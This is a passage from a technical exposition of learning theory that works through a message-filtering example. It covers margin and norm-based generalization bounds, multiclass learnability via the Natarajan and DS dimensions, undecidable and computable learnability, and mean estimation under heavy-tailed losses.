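Radₛ = (B/m) · E‖Σσᵢxᵢ‖ ≤ (B/m) · √(Σ‖xᵢ‖²) ≤ BR/√m.

The first inequality holds because the products of different messages' signs average to zero. The number of features does not appear. With probability at least 1 − δ, every such filter therefore satisfies

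L(h) ≤ (share of training messages with margin below γ) + 2BR/(γ√m) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

Suppose B = R = 1, the margin is 0.1, there are a million training messages and δ = 0.001. The second term is then 0.02 and the third is 0.0019, so the true risk is at most about 0.022 plus the share of training messages inside the margin. If that share is 1%, the true risk is at most 3.2%, whether there are 99 features or 99 million. Reducing the sum of the last two terms to 0.01 takes about 4.8 million messages.

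A margin of 0.1 can be a demanding condition. If the 99 features range from 0 to 1 and the constant feature is 1, a feature vector can have length up to 10. Dividing all the features by 10 makes R equal to 1, but for the same weights it also divides every margin by 10. This doesn't change the bound, which depends on B, R and γ only through the ratio BR/γ.

### A dimension that depends on the margin

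The *fat-shattering dimension* adds a margin to the pseudo-dimension. A class γ-shatters a set of inputs if each input has a threshold such that, for every subset, some function in the class is at least γ above the thresholds on the subset and at least γ below them on the other inputs. The fat-shattering dimension at γ is the size of the largest set that the class γ-shatters.

For linear scores with weight vectors of norm at most B and inputs of norm at most R, the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is at most (BR/γ)². To prove this, suppose the class γ-shatters k inputs, and give each input xᵢ a sign σᵢ. One weight vector scores the inputs with sign +1 at least γ above their thresholds and the rest at least γ below, and another does the reverse. Subtracting the second score from the first cancels the thresholds and leaves a difference of at least 2γ in the direction of each input's sign.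 Multiplying each difference by its sign and adding them up gives 2B · ‖Σσᵢxᵢ‖ ≥ 2γk. This holds for every choice of signs, and for some choice ‖Σσᵢxᵢ‖ is at most R√k, so k ≤ (BR/γ)².

With B = R = 1, a margin of 0.1 gives a limit of 100, which equals the VC dimension the operator's filters already have. A margin of 0.5 lowers the limit to 4.

### Faster rates

Larsen and Schalburg's *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) gives the best possible margin bound for linear filters, up to a constant factor. Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor's 1999 bound contained a factor ln²m, which Bartlett and Mendelson removed in 2002 using Rademacher complexity. The 2002 bound still had a term proportional to 1/√m even when no training message lay inside the margin. In that case, the gap in Larsen and Schalburg's bound falls almost as fast as 1/m. Leaving out their unspecified constant,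 the gap is about 0.001 in the example with a million messages, compared with 0.022 above. If 1% of messages lie inside the margin, it is about 0.003.

Larsen and Schalburg's proof builds on 2020 work by Grønlund and colleagues, who randomly project the filter and the messages into a space whose dimension is proportional to 1/γ² times a logarithm, and round the filter to a grid. If the margin is large, few messages change sides, so the filter behaves like a member of a finite class and the union bound applies. Larsen and Schalburg remove most of the remaining excess by showing that the rounding affects the sample and fresh messages similarly, so these effects largely cancel.

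*Localization* is a more general way to prove fast rates. It measures the Rademacher complexity of only the filters close to the best one, leaving out those so poor that ERM would never return them. In the realizable case, or under Massart noise, a filter with excess risk r disagrees with the best filter on a share of messages proportional to r. The filters with excess risk at most r therefore have complexity of about √(rd/m), ignoring constants and logarithms. If r is the excess risk of ERM, it is at most of this order, and r ≤ √(rd/m) implies r ≤ d/m. For the linear filters and a million messages, d/m is 0.0001, while √(d/m) is 0.01.

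### Deep networks

In a deep network, each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix. The *spectral norm* of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU units never increase the distance between two inputs, so the product of the layers' spectral norms limits how much a change in the message can change the score.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky used this product in a margin bound. For a ReLU network with spectral norms s₁ to s_L and inputs of length at most 1, the gap between the error rate and the share of training examples inside the margin is, apart from logarithms and the confidence term, of order

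(s₁ · … · s_L) · ( Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2) / (γ√m).

Here bᵢ is the distance between layer i's weights and a reference matrix chosen before training, such as zero or the starting weights, added up over the units in the layer. The proof builds a cover of the network one layer at a time. The spectral norms of the later layers limit how much an approximation error in one layer can grow, and Dudley's integral converts the cover of the whole network into a complexity bound. The network's width appears in the bound only inside a logarithm.

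With its explicit constants, the bound is far too large to be useful for the operator's ten-layer network. Suppose the network has one output for each label, the reference matrices are zero, and all one million training messages lie outside the margin. The bound's main term is then more than 140 for any choice of weights, but an error rate cannot exceed 1.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky used the bound to compare networks instead. They trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on photographs with correct labels and again with random ones. The raw margins were similar, but the margins divided by the complexity term were clearly smaller for random labels, so this measure detects a difference that the VC dimension cannot. When they added noise to the 100 images with the lowest margins, 5.86% of the labels flipped, compared with 0.04% for images with high margins.

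Other bounds use the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017) removes all explicit dependence on depth and width under additional assumptions, but the product of Frobenius norms can grow exponentially with depth. In *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) calculate that if each of the L layers has rank r, spectral norm 1 and equal nonzero singular values, the required sample grows like r^L. With rank 10 and ten layers, this factor is 10 billion. They also describe the spectral bounds as largely vacuous. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) adds that norm-based bounds can even rise when performance on new data improves.

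Recent work replaces these norms with quantities that are smaller in trained networks. Ledent and colleagues use low-rank weight matrices, which act on only a few directions of their input. For a network 347 units wide with rank-10 matrices, their bound requires about 35 times fewer examples than one based on counting parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) objects to bounds of this kind because experiments suggest that the low rank is in the features that networks compute, not in the weights. Its bound adapts to those features and can be exponentially tighter than a spectral bound.

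In *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, Lei and Xie (2026) study networks with one hidden layer. For each hidden unit, they multiply the distance its incoming weights move during training by the size of its outgoing weights, and they sum the products. Their bound on the complexity grows only logarithmically with width, and they prove a lower bound that matches it up to a constant. In their experiments, the resulting error bounds were below 1 even for networks with far more weights than training examples. Such bounds are informative, but they may still be far above the operator's 0.01.

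### Checking a margin bound

The operator must either fix the margin before seeing the data or accept a looser bound that allows choosing it afterwards. If the operator lists 1,000 possible margins in advance, from 0.001 to 1, and gives each a thousandth of δ, the 0.0219 in the linear example rises only to 0.0226. For networks, the bound must also hold across the possible norms of every layer. In Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's theorem, this raises the leading constant from 72 to 144 and adds further logarithmic terms.

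The norms must be those of the trained predictor. Multiplying all of a linear filter's weights by 10 makes every margin ten times larger without changing any label, so an operator who left B at 1 would wrongly get a main term ten times smaller. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shows that margin bounds for networks also fail without this normalization. For a linear filter, the operator can divide the trained weights by their length, which makes B equal to 1 and leaves only the margin to choose. R must cover every message that could arrive, unless the operator uses the version of the bound with the observed complexity.

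An operator usually cannot use a margin bound to decide beforehand how many messages to collect, because the share of messages inside the margin and a network's norms are known only after training. The 4.8 million messages in the linear example are enough only if training produces a filter with few messages inside a margin of 0.1.

The confidence term also remains, however wide the margin is. With δ = 0.001, √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) is above 0.01 for any sample of fewer than 34,539 messages, even if the class contains only one filter. A test set of 38,005 messages measures the error of any filter or network to within one percentage point, without any norms or margins. The margin bound, however, requires no held-out messages and covers every filter in the class at once, so the operator can compare filters on the training data and choose the one with the lowest bound.

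## More than two labels, and learnability that cannot be decided

Every filter so far has had two possible answers. Suppose the operator now sorts messages into k = 10 categories, such as harmless, spam, fraud and threat. The loss is still 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. With two labels, learnability, uniform convergence and the success of every ERM rule are each equivalent to finite VC dimension. With unlimited labels, these three properties are no longer equivalent to one another. In a still more general problem, whether a learner exists cannot be decided from the standard axioms of mathematics.

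### A fixed number of labels

The VC dimension has more than one natural extension to k labels. Daniely, Sabato and colleagues (2013), in *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle*, use two that go back to Natarajan's work of 1989:

- A class *graph-shatters* a set of messages if there is a reference labelling f such that, for every subset, some predictor agrees with f on the subset and disagrees with it on every other message.
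- A class *Natarajan-shatters* the set if there are two reference labellings, f and g, that differ on every message, and for every subset some predictor follows f on the subset and g on the rest.

The graph dimension, d_G, and the Natarajan dimension, d_N, are the sizes of the largest sets shattered in each sense. A predictor that follows g disagrees with f, so d_N is never larger than d_G. With two labels, both equal the VC dimension. In the realizable case, the number of examples that the best learner needs is at least

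C₁ · (d_N + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

and every ERM rule succeeds with

C₂ · (d_G · ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The lower bound holds because a Natarajan-shattered set contains a two-label problem of the same size. For the upper bound, Daniely and colleagues turn each predictor into a yes/no rule that takes a message and a label and outputs yes if the predictor gives the message that label. These rules have VC dimension d_G, so the two-label theorem applies to them. In the agnostic case, both bounds have ε² in the denominator and the ln(1/ε) factor disappears.

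The number of labels determines how far apart the two dimensions can be. By a theorem from 1995, d_G is at most 4.67 · log₂(k) · d_N. With ten categories, the graph dimension is therefore at most 15.5 times the Natarajan dimension, and with 50,000 labels, about the vocabulary of a language model, at most 73 times. The agnostic requirement for ERM thus grows at most in proportion to ln k. In the realizable case, Daniely and colleagues prove a bound in which ln k is added to ln(1/ε) instead of multiplying it:

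m = O( (d_N · (ln(1/ε) + ln k + ln d_N) + ln(1/δ)) / ε ).

When the number of labels k is finite, a class is learnable exactly when its Natarajan dimension is finite. When k is infinite, the upper bounds on sample complexity are infinite unless the graph dimension is finite.

### One ERM that learns and one that fails

Daniely and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong. In terms of messages, suppose the label is the name of the spam campaign a message belongs to, and a campaign's name is the complete list of its messages. There are infinitely many possible messages, and a set of messages is allowed if it is finite or leaves out only finitely many messages. For each allowed set A, the class contains a predictor that gives the label A to the messages in A and "none" to all others.

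A single example with a campaign label reveals the whole predictor, so a sample can leave the predictor undetermined only if every label is "none". In that case, one ERM rule predicts "none" for every message. It errs only on a campaign that is missing from the sample, so 688 messages are enough for the operator's ε and δ, the same number as for the two filters that disagree only about links.

Another ERM rule predicts that every message outside the sample belongs to one huge campaign. The resulting predictor is in the class and makes no mistakes on the sample. But if no campaign exists and the traffic is spread evenly over a million different messages, a predictor learned from a sample of 1,000 is wrong on at least 99.9% of the traffic. For any sample size, there is a distribution on which the rule's error is this high.

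Uniform convergence fails as well, because the class contains a predictor with an empirical risk of zero and a true risk near one. The class has a Natarajan dimension of 1, because a campaign label on one message fixes the labels of all the others. Its graph dimension is infinite, because for any finite set of messages, some predictor differs on exactly those messages from the reference labelling, which is "none" everywhere. Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification*, note that uniform convergence holds exactly when the graph dimension is finite.

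Daniely and colleagues suggest that a good ERM rule considers only a few hypotheses for each possible target, for example by predicting only labels that have appeared in the sample. They conjectured that every class has an ERM rule whose sample complexity depends on the Natarajan dimension and not on the number of labels. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014) disproved this in *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* by finding learnable classes that no proper learner can learn.

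A variant of the campaign example, similar to the earlier class of filters that each flag exactly 100 messages, shows how this can happen. Suppose every campaign contains exactly half of a pool of a million messages, and the traffic comes only from the half outside the true campaign. After 1,000 examples labelled "none", a proper learner must still choose a campaign and mislabels about half of the traffic, while an improper learner can answer "none" every time. Proper learners fail at every sample size if a single class includes ever larger pools with no messages in common, and each predictor labels all messages outside its own pool "elsewhere". An example labelled "none" then identifies the pool, but a proper learner still has to choose one of that pool's campaigns.

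### Pseudo-cubes

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz also proposed another dimension, now called the *DS dimension*. It replaces the complete set of combinations in Natarajan's definition with a looser structure called a *pseudo-cube*. A pseudo-cube of dimension d is a finite, non-empty set of label sequences of length d in which, for every sequence and every position, the set contains another sequence that differs only at that position. The DS dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class produces a pseudo-cube.

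A small example comes from Xiaoyu Li (2026), in *Learning a Group Element from Its Action*, which studies the learning of permutations. Suppose three anonymous accounts belong to persons 1, 2 and 3, one account each, and the learner has to work out who owns which. There are six possible matchings. On the first two accounts they produce the label pairs

(1,2), (3,2), (3,1), (2,1), (2,3), (1,3).

Each pair differs from the next in exactly one position, as does the last from the first, so the six form a ring. The changes around the ring alternate between the first and second positions, so every pair has one neighbour that differs in the first position and one that differs in the second. This makes the ring a pseudo-cube of dimension 2. The class does not Natarajan-shatter the two accounts, because that would require two possible owners for the first account and two for the second, in all four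 combinations. Since nobody owns both accounts, the four owners would have to be different people, but there are only three.

Pseudo-cubes obstruct learning in the same way as shattered sets. If the correct sequence is equally likely to be any member of the pseudo-cube, and the learner sees every label except one, at least two equally likely sequences fit what it sees, so it gets the missing label wrong at least half the time. The argument needs a finite pseudo-cube, because no distribution gives equal probability to infinitely many sequences. Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues (2022), in *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability*, describe an infinite class that is learnable even though every predictor in it has a neighbour at every input.

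Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz had shown that a class with infinite DS dimension is not learnable. Brukhim and colleagues proved the converse, so a class is PAC learnable if and only if its DS dimension is finite, however many labels there are. They also settled an old question by showing that finite Natarajan dimension does not guarantee learnability. Using a construction from topology, they built a class with Natarajan dimension 1 and infinite DS dimension, which is therefore not learnable. Even their three-dimensional illustration uses 54 label sequences and 27 labels.

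### Learning a short list first

Their proof that a finite DS dimension is enough starts with predicting one hidden label. As in the optimal agnostic learner described earlier, a prediction rule amounts to a set of arrows, each pointing to one of the labellings that fit the visible labels. With many labels, more than two labellings may fit. If the DS dimension is d and there are d + 1 messages, some rule predicts at least one of the d + 1 labels correctly when each is hidden in turn. A learner given d random examples is therefore right about a new message with probability at least 1/(d + 1).

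This is a weak guarantee. For d = 2 the error could be as high as two thirds, and the usual methods for strengthening a weak learner need an error below one half. Brukhim and colleagues avoid this problem with *list learning*, in which the learner returns several labels for each message and succeeds if the correct one is among them. The learner trains the weak rule on every group of d examples in a sample of d + t and lists the resulting predictions. The correct label is on the list with probability at least (t + 1)/(d + t + 1). With d = 2 and nine examples, there are 36 groups and the probability is at least 80%.

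Once the learner has a good list, only a few labels remain possible for each message, and the Natarajan dimension is enough to control the choice among them. But the learner can't safely discard every hypothesis that gives some message a label outside its list. Suppose the class consists of all hypotheses that label finitely many messages 1 or 2 and the rest 0, while the list for every message is {1, 2}. Every hypothesis would then be discarded, even though any finite sample with labels 1 and 2 fits one of them. The second stage therefore considers only how hypotheses label the sample and the new message.

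A small part of the sample, about d^(3/2) · log n of its n examples, determines the final predictor, which classifies the whole sample correctly. The remaining examples work much like a test set, so this kind of *sample compression* implies low error on new messages. The resulting sample complexity is about (d^(3/2) + log(1/δ))/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

List learning is also useful in its own right, for instance when a doctor wants a few likely diagnoses. *A Characterization of List Learnability* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2022) shows that a class is learnable with lists of length ℓ if and only if its ℓ-DS dimension is finite. This dimension requires at least ℓ neighbours in each position, where the DS dimension requires one. For the three accounts, the dimension falls from 2 to 1 when the learner may name two people.

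### The exact rate

Pabbaraju (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, removes the extra factor of √d. In the realizable case, the number of examples that is sufficient is

m ≥ 9.64 · (d_DS + ln(2/δ)) / ε,

which matches a known lower bound up to a constant factor. The proof confirms a conjecture that Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz made in 2014 about the *density* of a class. In the hidden-label task, the density is the number of labels that the best rule gets wrong, averaged over the labellings. For the ring of six pairs, it is one out of two. Pabbaraju proves that the density never exceeds the DS dimension, however many messages there are, so the share of wrong predictions falls at least as fast as d_DS/m. The learner takes a majority vote among rules trained on longer and longer initial parts of the sample.

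With two labels, the DS dimension equals the VC dimension, so the formula also covers the operator's original linear filters. Because its constant is small, it gives about 103,700 messages, less than half the 222,498 from counting filters with 32 bits per parameter. Earlier voting methods with the optimal rate had far larger constants. But to classify one message, each rule may have to compare up to about 10³⁴⁵ labellings, so the saving in data is of no practical use unless someone finds a faster method.

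The agnostic case involves both dimensions. Cohen and colleagues proved a bound in which the Natarajan dimension is divided by ε² and the complexity of realizable learning only by ε. With Pabbaraju's result, this becomes

d_DS/ε + (d_N + ln(1/δ))/ε²,

up to constants and logarithms. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) explains the division of labour: the DS dimension controls whether the correct label gets onto the list, and the Natarajan dimension controls the choice from the list. For a class with d_N = 1 and d_DS = 100, the expression comes to about 89,000 at the operator's ε and δ. Dividing the DS dimension by ε² instead would give about 1.07 million.

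In the agnostic case, a list that usually contains the correct label may still be useless. Cohen and colleagues consider predictors that always give the same label. Suppose one third of messages have the label 0, and the rest are spread at random over K other labels. A list of those K labels contains the correct one two thirds of the time, but anyone choosing from it is right on only 2/(3K) of messages. The best constant predictor, which always answers 0, is right on one third. A useful list has to include the correct label on nearly all messages where the best predictor is right, and Cohen and colleagues build one that does.

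### Fixed rankings and chains of thought

The optimal learners are complicated, so theorists have looked for a simple rule to replace ERM. One candidate, *local regularization*, gives each hypothesis a score that may depend on the new input but not on the sample, then predicts with the lowest-scoring hypothesis that fits the sample. *Local Regularization Does Not Characterize Multiclass PAC Learnability* (Hou, preprint, July 2026) proves that at least one learnable class cannot be learned this way.

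In Hou's example, an input lists the results of a tournament in which every player meets every other once. A hypothesis picks two players, and the label is the winner of their match. Once both players have appeared as labels, the learner has identified the pair. If only one has appeared, the learner can keep predicting that player, and 761 examples are enough for the operator's ε and δ.

A local regularizer has to rank the pairs for each tournament before it receives any examples. Suppose player v has won the relevant match in every training example. All pairs in which v won every time fit the examples, and if there are enough players, some wrong pairs fit by chance. In a new tournament, the regularizer uses the fitting pair it ranks first, so it errs if v lost that pair's match. Tournaments contain many cycles in which u beats v, v beats w and w beats u, and no ranking can put the won match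 ahead of the lost one for all three players. Hou shows that the average error therefore stays above about 0.77% for suitable targets at arbitrarily large sample sizes. The result leaves open whether scores that may depend on the unlabelled sample would work.

Another July preprint, Zhiyuan Li's *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026), treats an entire chain of reasoning as one label. A language model produces the chain one token at a time, and one wrong token makes the whole chain wrong. If a predictor made independent errors on 0.1% of tokens, it would get a whole 1,000-token chain right only 37% of the time. Longer chains might therefore seem to require more training examples.

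In the realizable case, longer chains do not require more training examples. If the rule for the next token comes from a class with DS dimension d, then O((d + ln(1/δ))/ε) complete chains are enough to learn a predictor that gets all but a fraction ε of chains entirely right. The same rule produces every token, so a longer chain carries more information about the rule. Earlier bounds either grew with the logarithm of the length or used a larger measure of the class.

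The DS dimension of complete chains can exceed that of the next-token rule, and in Li's example it rises from 2 to at least 3. Li's proof therefore introduces a *parity dimension*, which is never larger than the DS dimension and does not increase from the next-token rule to complete chains. The theorem assumes that a deterministic rule in the class produced every training chain and that the learner sees all the intermediate tokens. The bound can also still depend on chain length through d. For example, Yang and colleagues' upper bound for hard-attention transformers grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

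### Estimating the maximum

The DS dimension determines learnability for predictors with any number of labels. In *Learnability Can Be Undecidable* (2019), Shai Ben-David, Pavel Hrubeš, Shay Moran, Amir Shpilka and Amir Yehudayoff studied a learning problem other than prediction, called *estimating the maximum* (EMX). The learner sees unlabelled examples from an unknown distribution and must choose, from a given family of sets, one whose probability is close to the highest possible. A website might face this problem when choosing a single advertisement, if each one appeals to a different set of visitors.

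In their key example, the family consists of all finite sets of numbers between 0 and 1. The distribution is concentrated on finitely many numbers, so some set in the family has probability 1. Returning only the numbers in the sample is not enough. If the distribution is spread evenly over a million numbers, 1,000 examples cover at most 0.1% of it, so the learner has to return a finite set that also contains most of the others.

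This is easy with whole numbers. The learner returns every number from 0 up to the largest in the sample, and 688 examples are enough for the operator's ε and δ. This is again a form of sample compression, because the largest example alone determines the answer.

No such method based on a single example works for the numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose each number x determined a finite set F(x), and for any two numbers x and y, either F(x) contained y or F(y) contained x. Take an infinite list of numbers, such as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, .... All the numbers in their sets could be put in one list, and no list contains every number between 0 and 1, so some y is in none of these sets. F(y) must then contain every number on the original list, which is impossible because F(y) is finite.

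Two examples are enough if the continuum hypothesis is true. This hypothesis, which came up earlier in connection with measurability, is that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of numbers between 0 and 1. It implies that the numbers between 0 and 1 can be put in an order, different from the usual one, in which all the numbers before any one of them can be listed as first, second, third and so on. The learner finds x, the sample point that comes last in this order, and then y, the sample point furthest down the list of numbers before x. It returns x and everything in that list up to y. This set is finite and contains the whole sample. A union bound over all pairs of examples shows that about 2,150 examples are enough for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001.

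If the continuum hypothesis is false, the learner may need to keep more examples, one more for each further step up in infinite size. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues prove that a learner exists exactly when the set of numbers between 0 and 1 is only finitely many such steps larger than the set of whole numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis. The axioms are also compatible with infinitely many steps, in which case no EMX learner exists. They therefore neither prove nor refute that the learner exists.

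*On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning* (2025) distinguishes two senses in which a dimension can characterize learnability. The weaker requires only that the dimension be finite for exactly the learnable classes, and the stronger also requires it to appear in both the upper and lower bounds on the sample size. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues conclude that no dimension can characterize EMX learnability, even in the weaker sense, if it depends only on finite patterns of points and sets, as the VC, Natarajan and DS dimensions do. The finite subsets of the whole numbers form the same finite patterns as the finite subsets of any larger infinite set, so any such dimension has the same value for both families. But the first family is learnable, and the second is not if the larger set is big enough.

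### Learners that a computer can run

One objection is that this result depends on treating a learner as an arbitrary function on an infinite set. The order used above exists by the axiom of choice, which gives no way of computing it. Computers also store numbers with finitely many digits, and the method for whole numbers works on those. The EMX result therefore does not affect the operator, but requiring learners to be computer programs does not restore the simple link between dimension and learnability.

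Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2020) studied this requirement in *On Learnability with Computable Learners*. In *computable PAC learning*, a program must carry out the learning and be able to evaluate the predictor it returns. They showed that some classes of finite VC dimension have no computable proper learner in the agnostic case.

The reason is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. With all programs and messages numbered, the class contains one filter for each program i that eventually stops, and that filter flags only message i. No filter flags two messages, so the VC dimension is 1. A computer can list the class by running all the programs side by side and adding the matching filter whenever one stops.

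A proper learner might receive a sample containing only copies of message i, labelled harmful. If program i stops, the class contains a perfect filter for this traffic, and the learner must return a filter that flags message i. If program i never stops, no filter in the class flags message i, so the returned filter does not either. Checking whether the returned filter flags message i would therefore solve the halting problem, so no program can be such a learner, even with unlimited running time.

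An improper learner avoids the difficulty by using all filters that flag exactly one message, whether or not the corresponding program stops. This larger class also has VC dimension 1, and ERM over it is easy to compute. Improper learning does not always help, however. *On Characterizations of Learnability with Computable Learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) constructs a class of finite VC dimension whose members a program can list, but which has no computable learner, proper or improper. The operator's linear filters with 32 bits per parameter cannot cause this problem, because a program can find the best one on any sample by trying all 2^3200.

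## Losses without an upper limit

In nearly all the results so far, one message could add only a limited amount to the loss. If an operator measures the loss in money, there may be no such limit. Most missed messages cost nothing, but a single missed fraud could cost £1,000,000 or more. The logarithmic loss that developers use to train language models also has no upper limit, nor does squared error when the quantity to predict is unbounded.

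### What the limit does in the proofs

The sample size from Hoeffding's inequality grows with the square of the range of the loss, so the inequality gives no finite sample size when the loss is unbounded. The Rademacher bounds need a bounded loss for two reasons. McDiarmid's inequality assumes that changing one example changes the average only slightly, and the contraction lemma assumes that the slope of the loss is bounded, which is true of squared error only on a bounded interval.

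Suppose a filter costs £1,000,000 on one message in a million and nothing on the rest. Its true risk is £1 per message. A sample of 10,000 messages has a 99% chance of containing no costly message, in which case the empirical risk is zero. In the other 1% of samples the empirical risk is at least £100, so a sample of this size always misses the true risk by at least £1.

A better formula cannot solve this. If every loss in the sample is zero, nobody can tell this filter from one that never costs anything. To estimate the risk to within £0.40 with δ = 0.001, the operator therefore needs at least 6.9 million messages, enough to make an all-zero sample sufficiently unlikely. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of 24 trillion because it uses only the range of the loss and does not account for how rarely the large value occurs.

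### Weaker conditions on the tail

A condition on the *tail*, meaning the probabilities of very large losses, can replace the upper limit. Let X be the loss of one fixed filter on a random message, μ its mean and σ² its variance. The conditions below are in order, roughly from strongest to weakest.

A loss is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter s if E[e^(λ(X−μ))] ≤ e^(s²λ²/2) for every number λ. Large deviations are then about as rare as under a bell curve with standard deviation s, and

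P( |average − μ| > ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−mε²/(2s²)).

The operator has to know s. Losses between 0 and 1 satisfy the condition with s = 1/2, which gives Hoeffding's inequality again.

A *sub-exponential* loss, such as a waiting time that follows an exponential distribution, has to meet the same condition only for λ between −1/b and 1/b. With ν in place of s, the bound becomes

2 · exp(−m · min( ε²/(2ν²), ε/(2b) )).

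The operator has to know both ν and b. The second term matters only if ε is above ν²/b, so for a small ε the heavier tail does not increase the required sample size.

*Bernstein's condition* covers much the same losses but separates the variance from the scale b of the large values. It requires E|X − μ|^k ≤ (k!/2) · σ² · b^(k−2) for every whole number k from 3 upwards, and gives

2 · exp(−mε² / (2(σ² + bε))).

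A loss between 0 and M meets the condition with b = M/3. In the fraud example, σ² is about a million (in squared pounds), so an operator who knew this in advance would need about 108 million messages instead of 24 trillion.

If the operator knows only a limit on the variance, Chebyshev's inequality gives

P( |average − μ| > ε ) ≤ σ²/(mε²).

The number of messages needed now grows in proportion to 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ). Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, explain that this is essentially the best possible bound for the plain average, because some distributions come close to it. Other estimators do much better than the average.

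### The median of means

The *median-of-means* estimator has three steps:

1. Divide the sample into k blocks of equal size.
2. Compute the average loss in each block.
3. Return the median of those averages.

Suppose losses are usually between £0 and £4, with an average of £2, but one in 10,000 is £700. The true mean is about £2.07. The operator has 15 losses in five blocks:

| Block | Losses | Average |
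|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0, 4, 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 700 | 235 |
| 5 | 3, 2, 4 | 3 |

The median of the averages is 2, while the plain average of all 15 losses is 48.6. The extreme loss affects only one block's average, and the median stays the same however large that average is. The median of the individual losses can be a poor estimate of the mean, because the two can be far apart in a lopsided distribution. Averaging within blocks first brings them closer together.

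The proof assumes only that the losses have a finite variance σ². By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of a block of n losses is within 2σ/√n of the mean with probability at least 3/4. The median of the k block averages can be further away only if at least half of those averages are. Each average is further away with probability at most 1/4, so Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the blocks instead of the losses, shows that this happens to half of them or more with probability at most e^(−k/8).

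For δ = 0.001, 56 blocks are enough for the median of means. If σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, each block needs 40,000 messages, which makes 2.24 million in total, compared with 10 million for the plain average. Reducing δ to one in a million raises the total to 4.44 million for the median of means and 10 billion for the plain average. At δ = 0.05, however, the plain average has the better bound, because the constant for the median of means is large.

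The operator has to choose δ before computing the estimate, because δ determines the number of blocks. Lugosi and Mendelson show that this is unavoidable when the variance is known only to be finite, because no single estimator then has errors of sub-Gaussian size at widely different values of δ.

The median of means protects against samples with too many extreme losses, but not against samples with too few. In the fraud example, 2.24 million messages contain about two costly ones, so nearly all of the 56 block averages are zero and so is the median. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees an error of at most £10 when σ = £1,000. Guaranteeing an error of at most £0.40 would take 1.4 billion messages.

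### Catoni's estimator

The plain average is the number y for which the deviations X − y add up to zero. Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, multiplies each deviation by a small factor, applies a function ψ that grows only logarithmically, and finds the y for which the results add up to zero. One choice is ψ(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0, with ψ(−x) = −ψ(x). With σ = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the factor is about 0.01. A deviation of £10 then becomes 0.1, which ψ leaves almost unchanged, while a deviation of £10,000 becomes 100, which ψ reduces to about 8.5.

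With these values, Catoni's bound requires about 152,000 messages, almost the same as for sub-Gaussian losses. No estimator could work with fewer than about 108,000, because that many are needed for normally distributed data, for which the plain average is optimal. Catoni's factor depends on the variance, so the operator needs an upper limit on the variance to run the method. The median of means doesn't need this limit, although its error bound still contains σ.

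If the variance is infinite, the median of means still works if some moment of order greater than 1 is finite. For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.001 and E|X − μ|^1.5 = 1, the formula in Lugosi and Mendelson's survey gives 42 billion messages, and their lower-bound argument shows that every method needs at least about 6 million. The table compares the requirements at the same ε and δ, with the scale parameters set to 1.

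| Condition | Known beforehand | Estimator | Messages sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian | s | Plain average | 152,000 |
| Sub-exponential | ν and b | Plain average | 152,000 |
| Bernstein's condition | σ and b | Plain average | 154,000 |
| Finite variance | Limit on σ | Plain average | 10 million |
| Finite variance | Limit on σ | Median of means | 2.24 million |
| Finite variance | Limit on σ | Catoni | 152,000 |
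| Finite moment of order 1.5 | Limit on that moment | Median of means | 42 billion |

### Choosing a filter

To choose a filter, the operator can use a robust estimate of each filter's risk in place of the empirical risk and return the filter with the lowest estimate. The union bound divides δ among the filters, so the dependence on δ is decisive. Catoni gives the example of selecting 10 parameters out of 100. There are about 1.7 · 10¹³ possible selections, so an overall failure probability of 5% leaves about 3 · 10⁻¹⁵ for each.

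If the loss of every linear filter with 32 bits per parameter has a variance of at most 1, Chebyshev's inequality and the union bound require about 10⁹⁷¹ messages. The median of means needs 2.8 billion, and Catoni's estimator needs 178 million.

For an infinite class, the union bound needs a finite set of representatives. Høgsgaard and Paudice (2025), in *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means*, adapt Vapnik and Chervonenkis's second-sample argument. If the median of means is wrong for some function, at least half of that function's block averages are wrong, while nearly all of its block averages in a second sample are right. Swapping blocks at random between the two samples would rarely leave such an imbalance. The representatives have to match only most of the block averages, so a few extreme losses do not invalidate the argument.

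The theorem covers moments of any order p above 1 and up to 2. If v limits the p-th central moment of every function and N is the number of representatives, the sample size is of order

(v/ε^p)^(1/(p−1)) · (ln N + ln(1/δ)).

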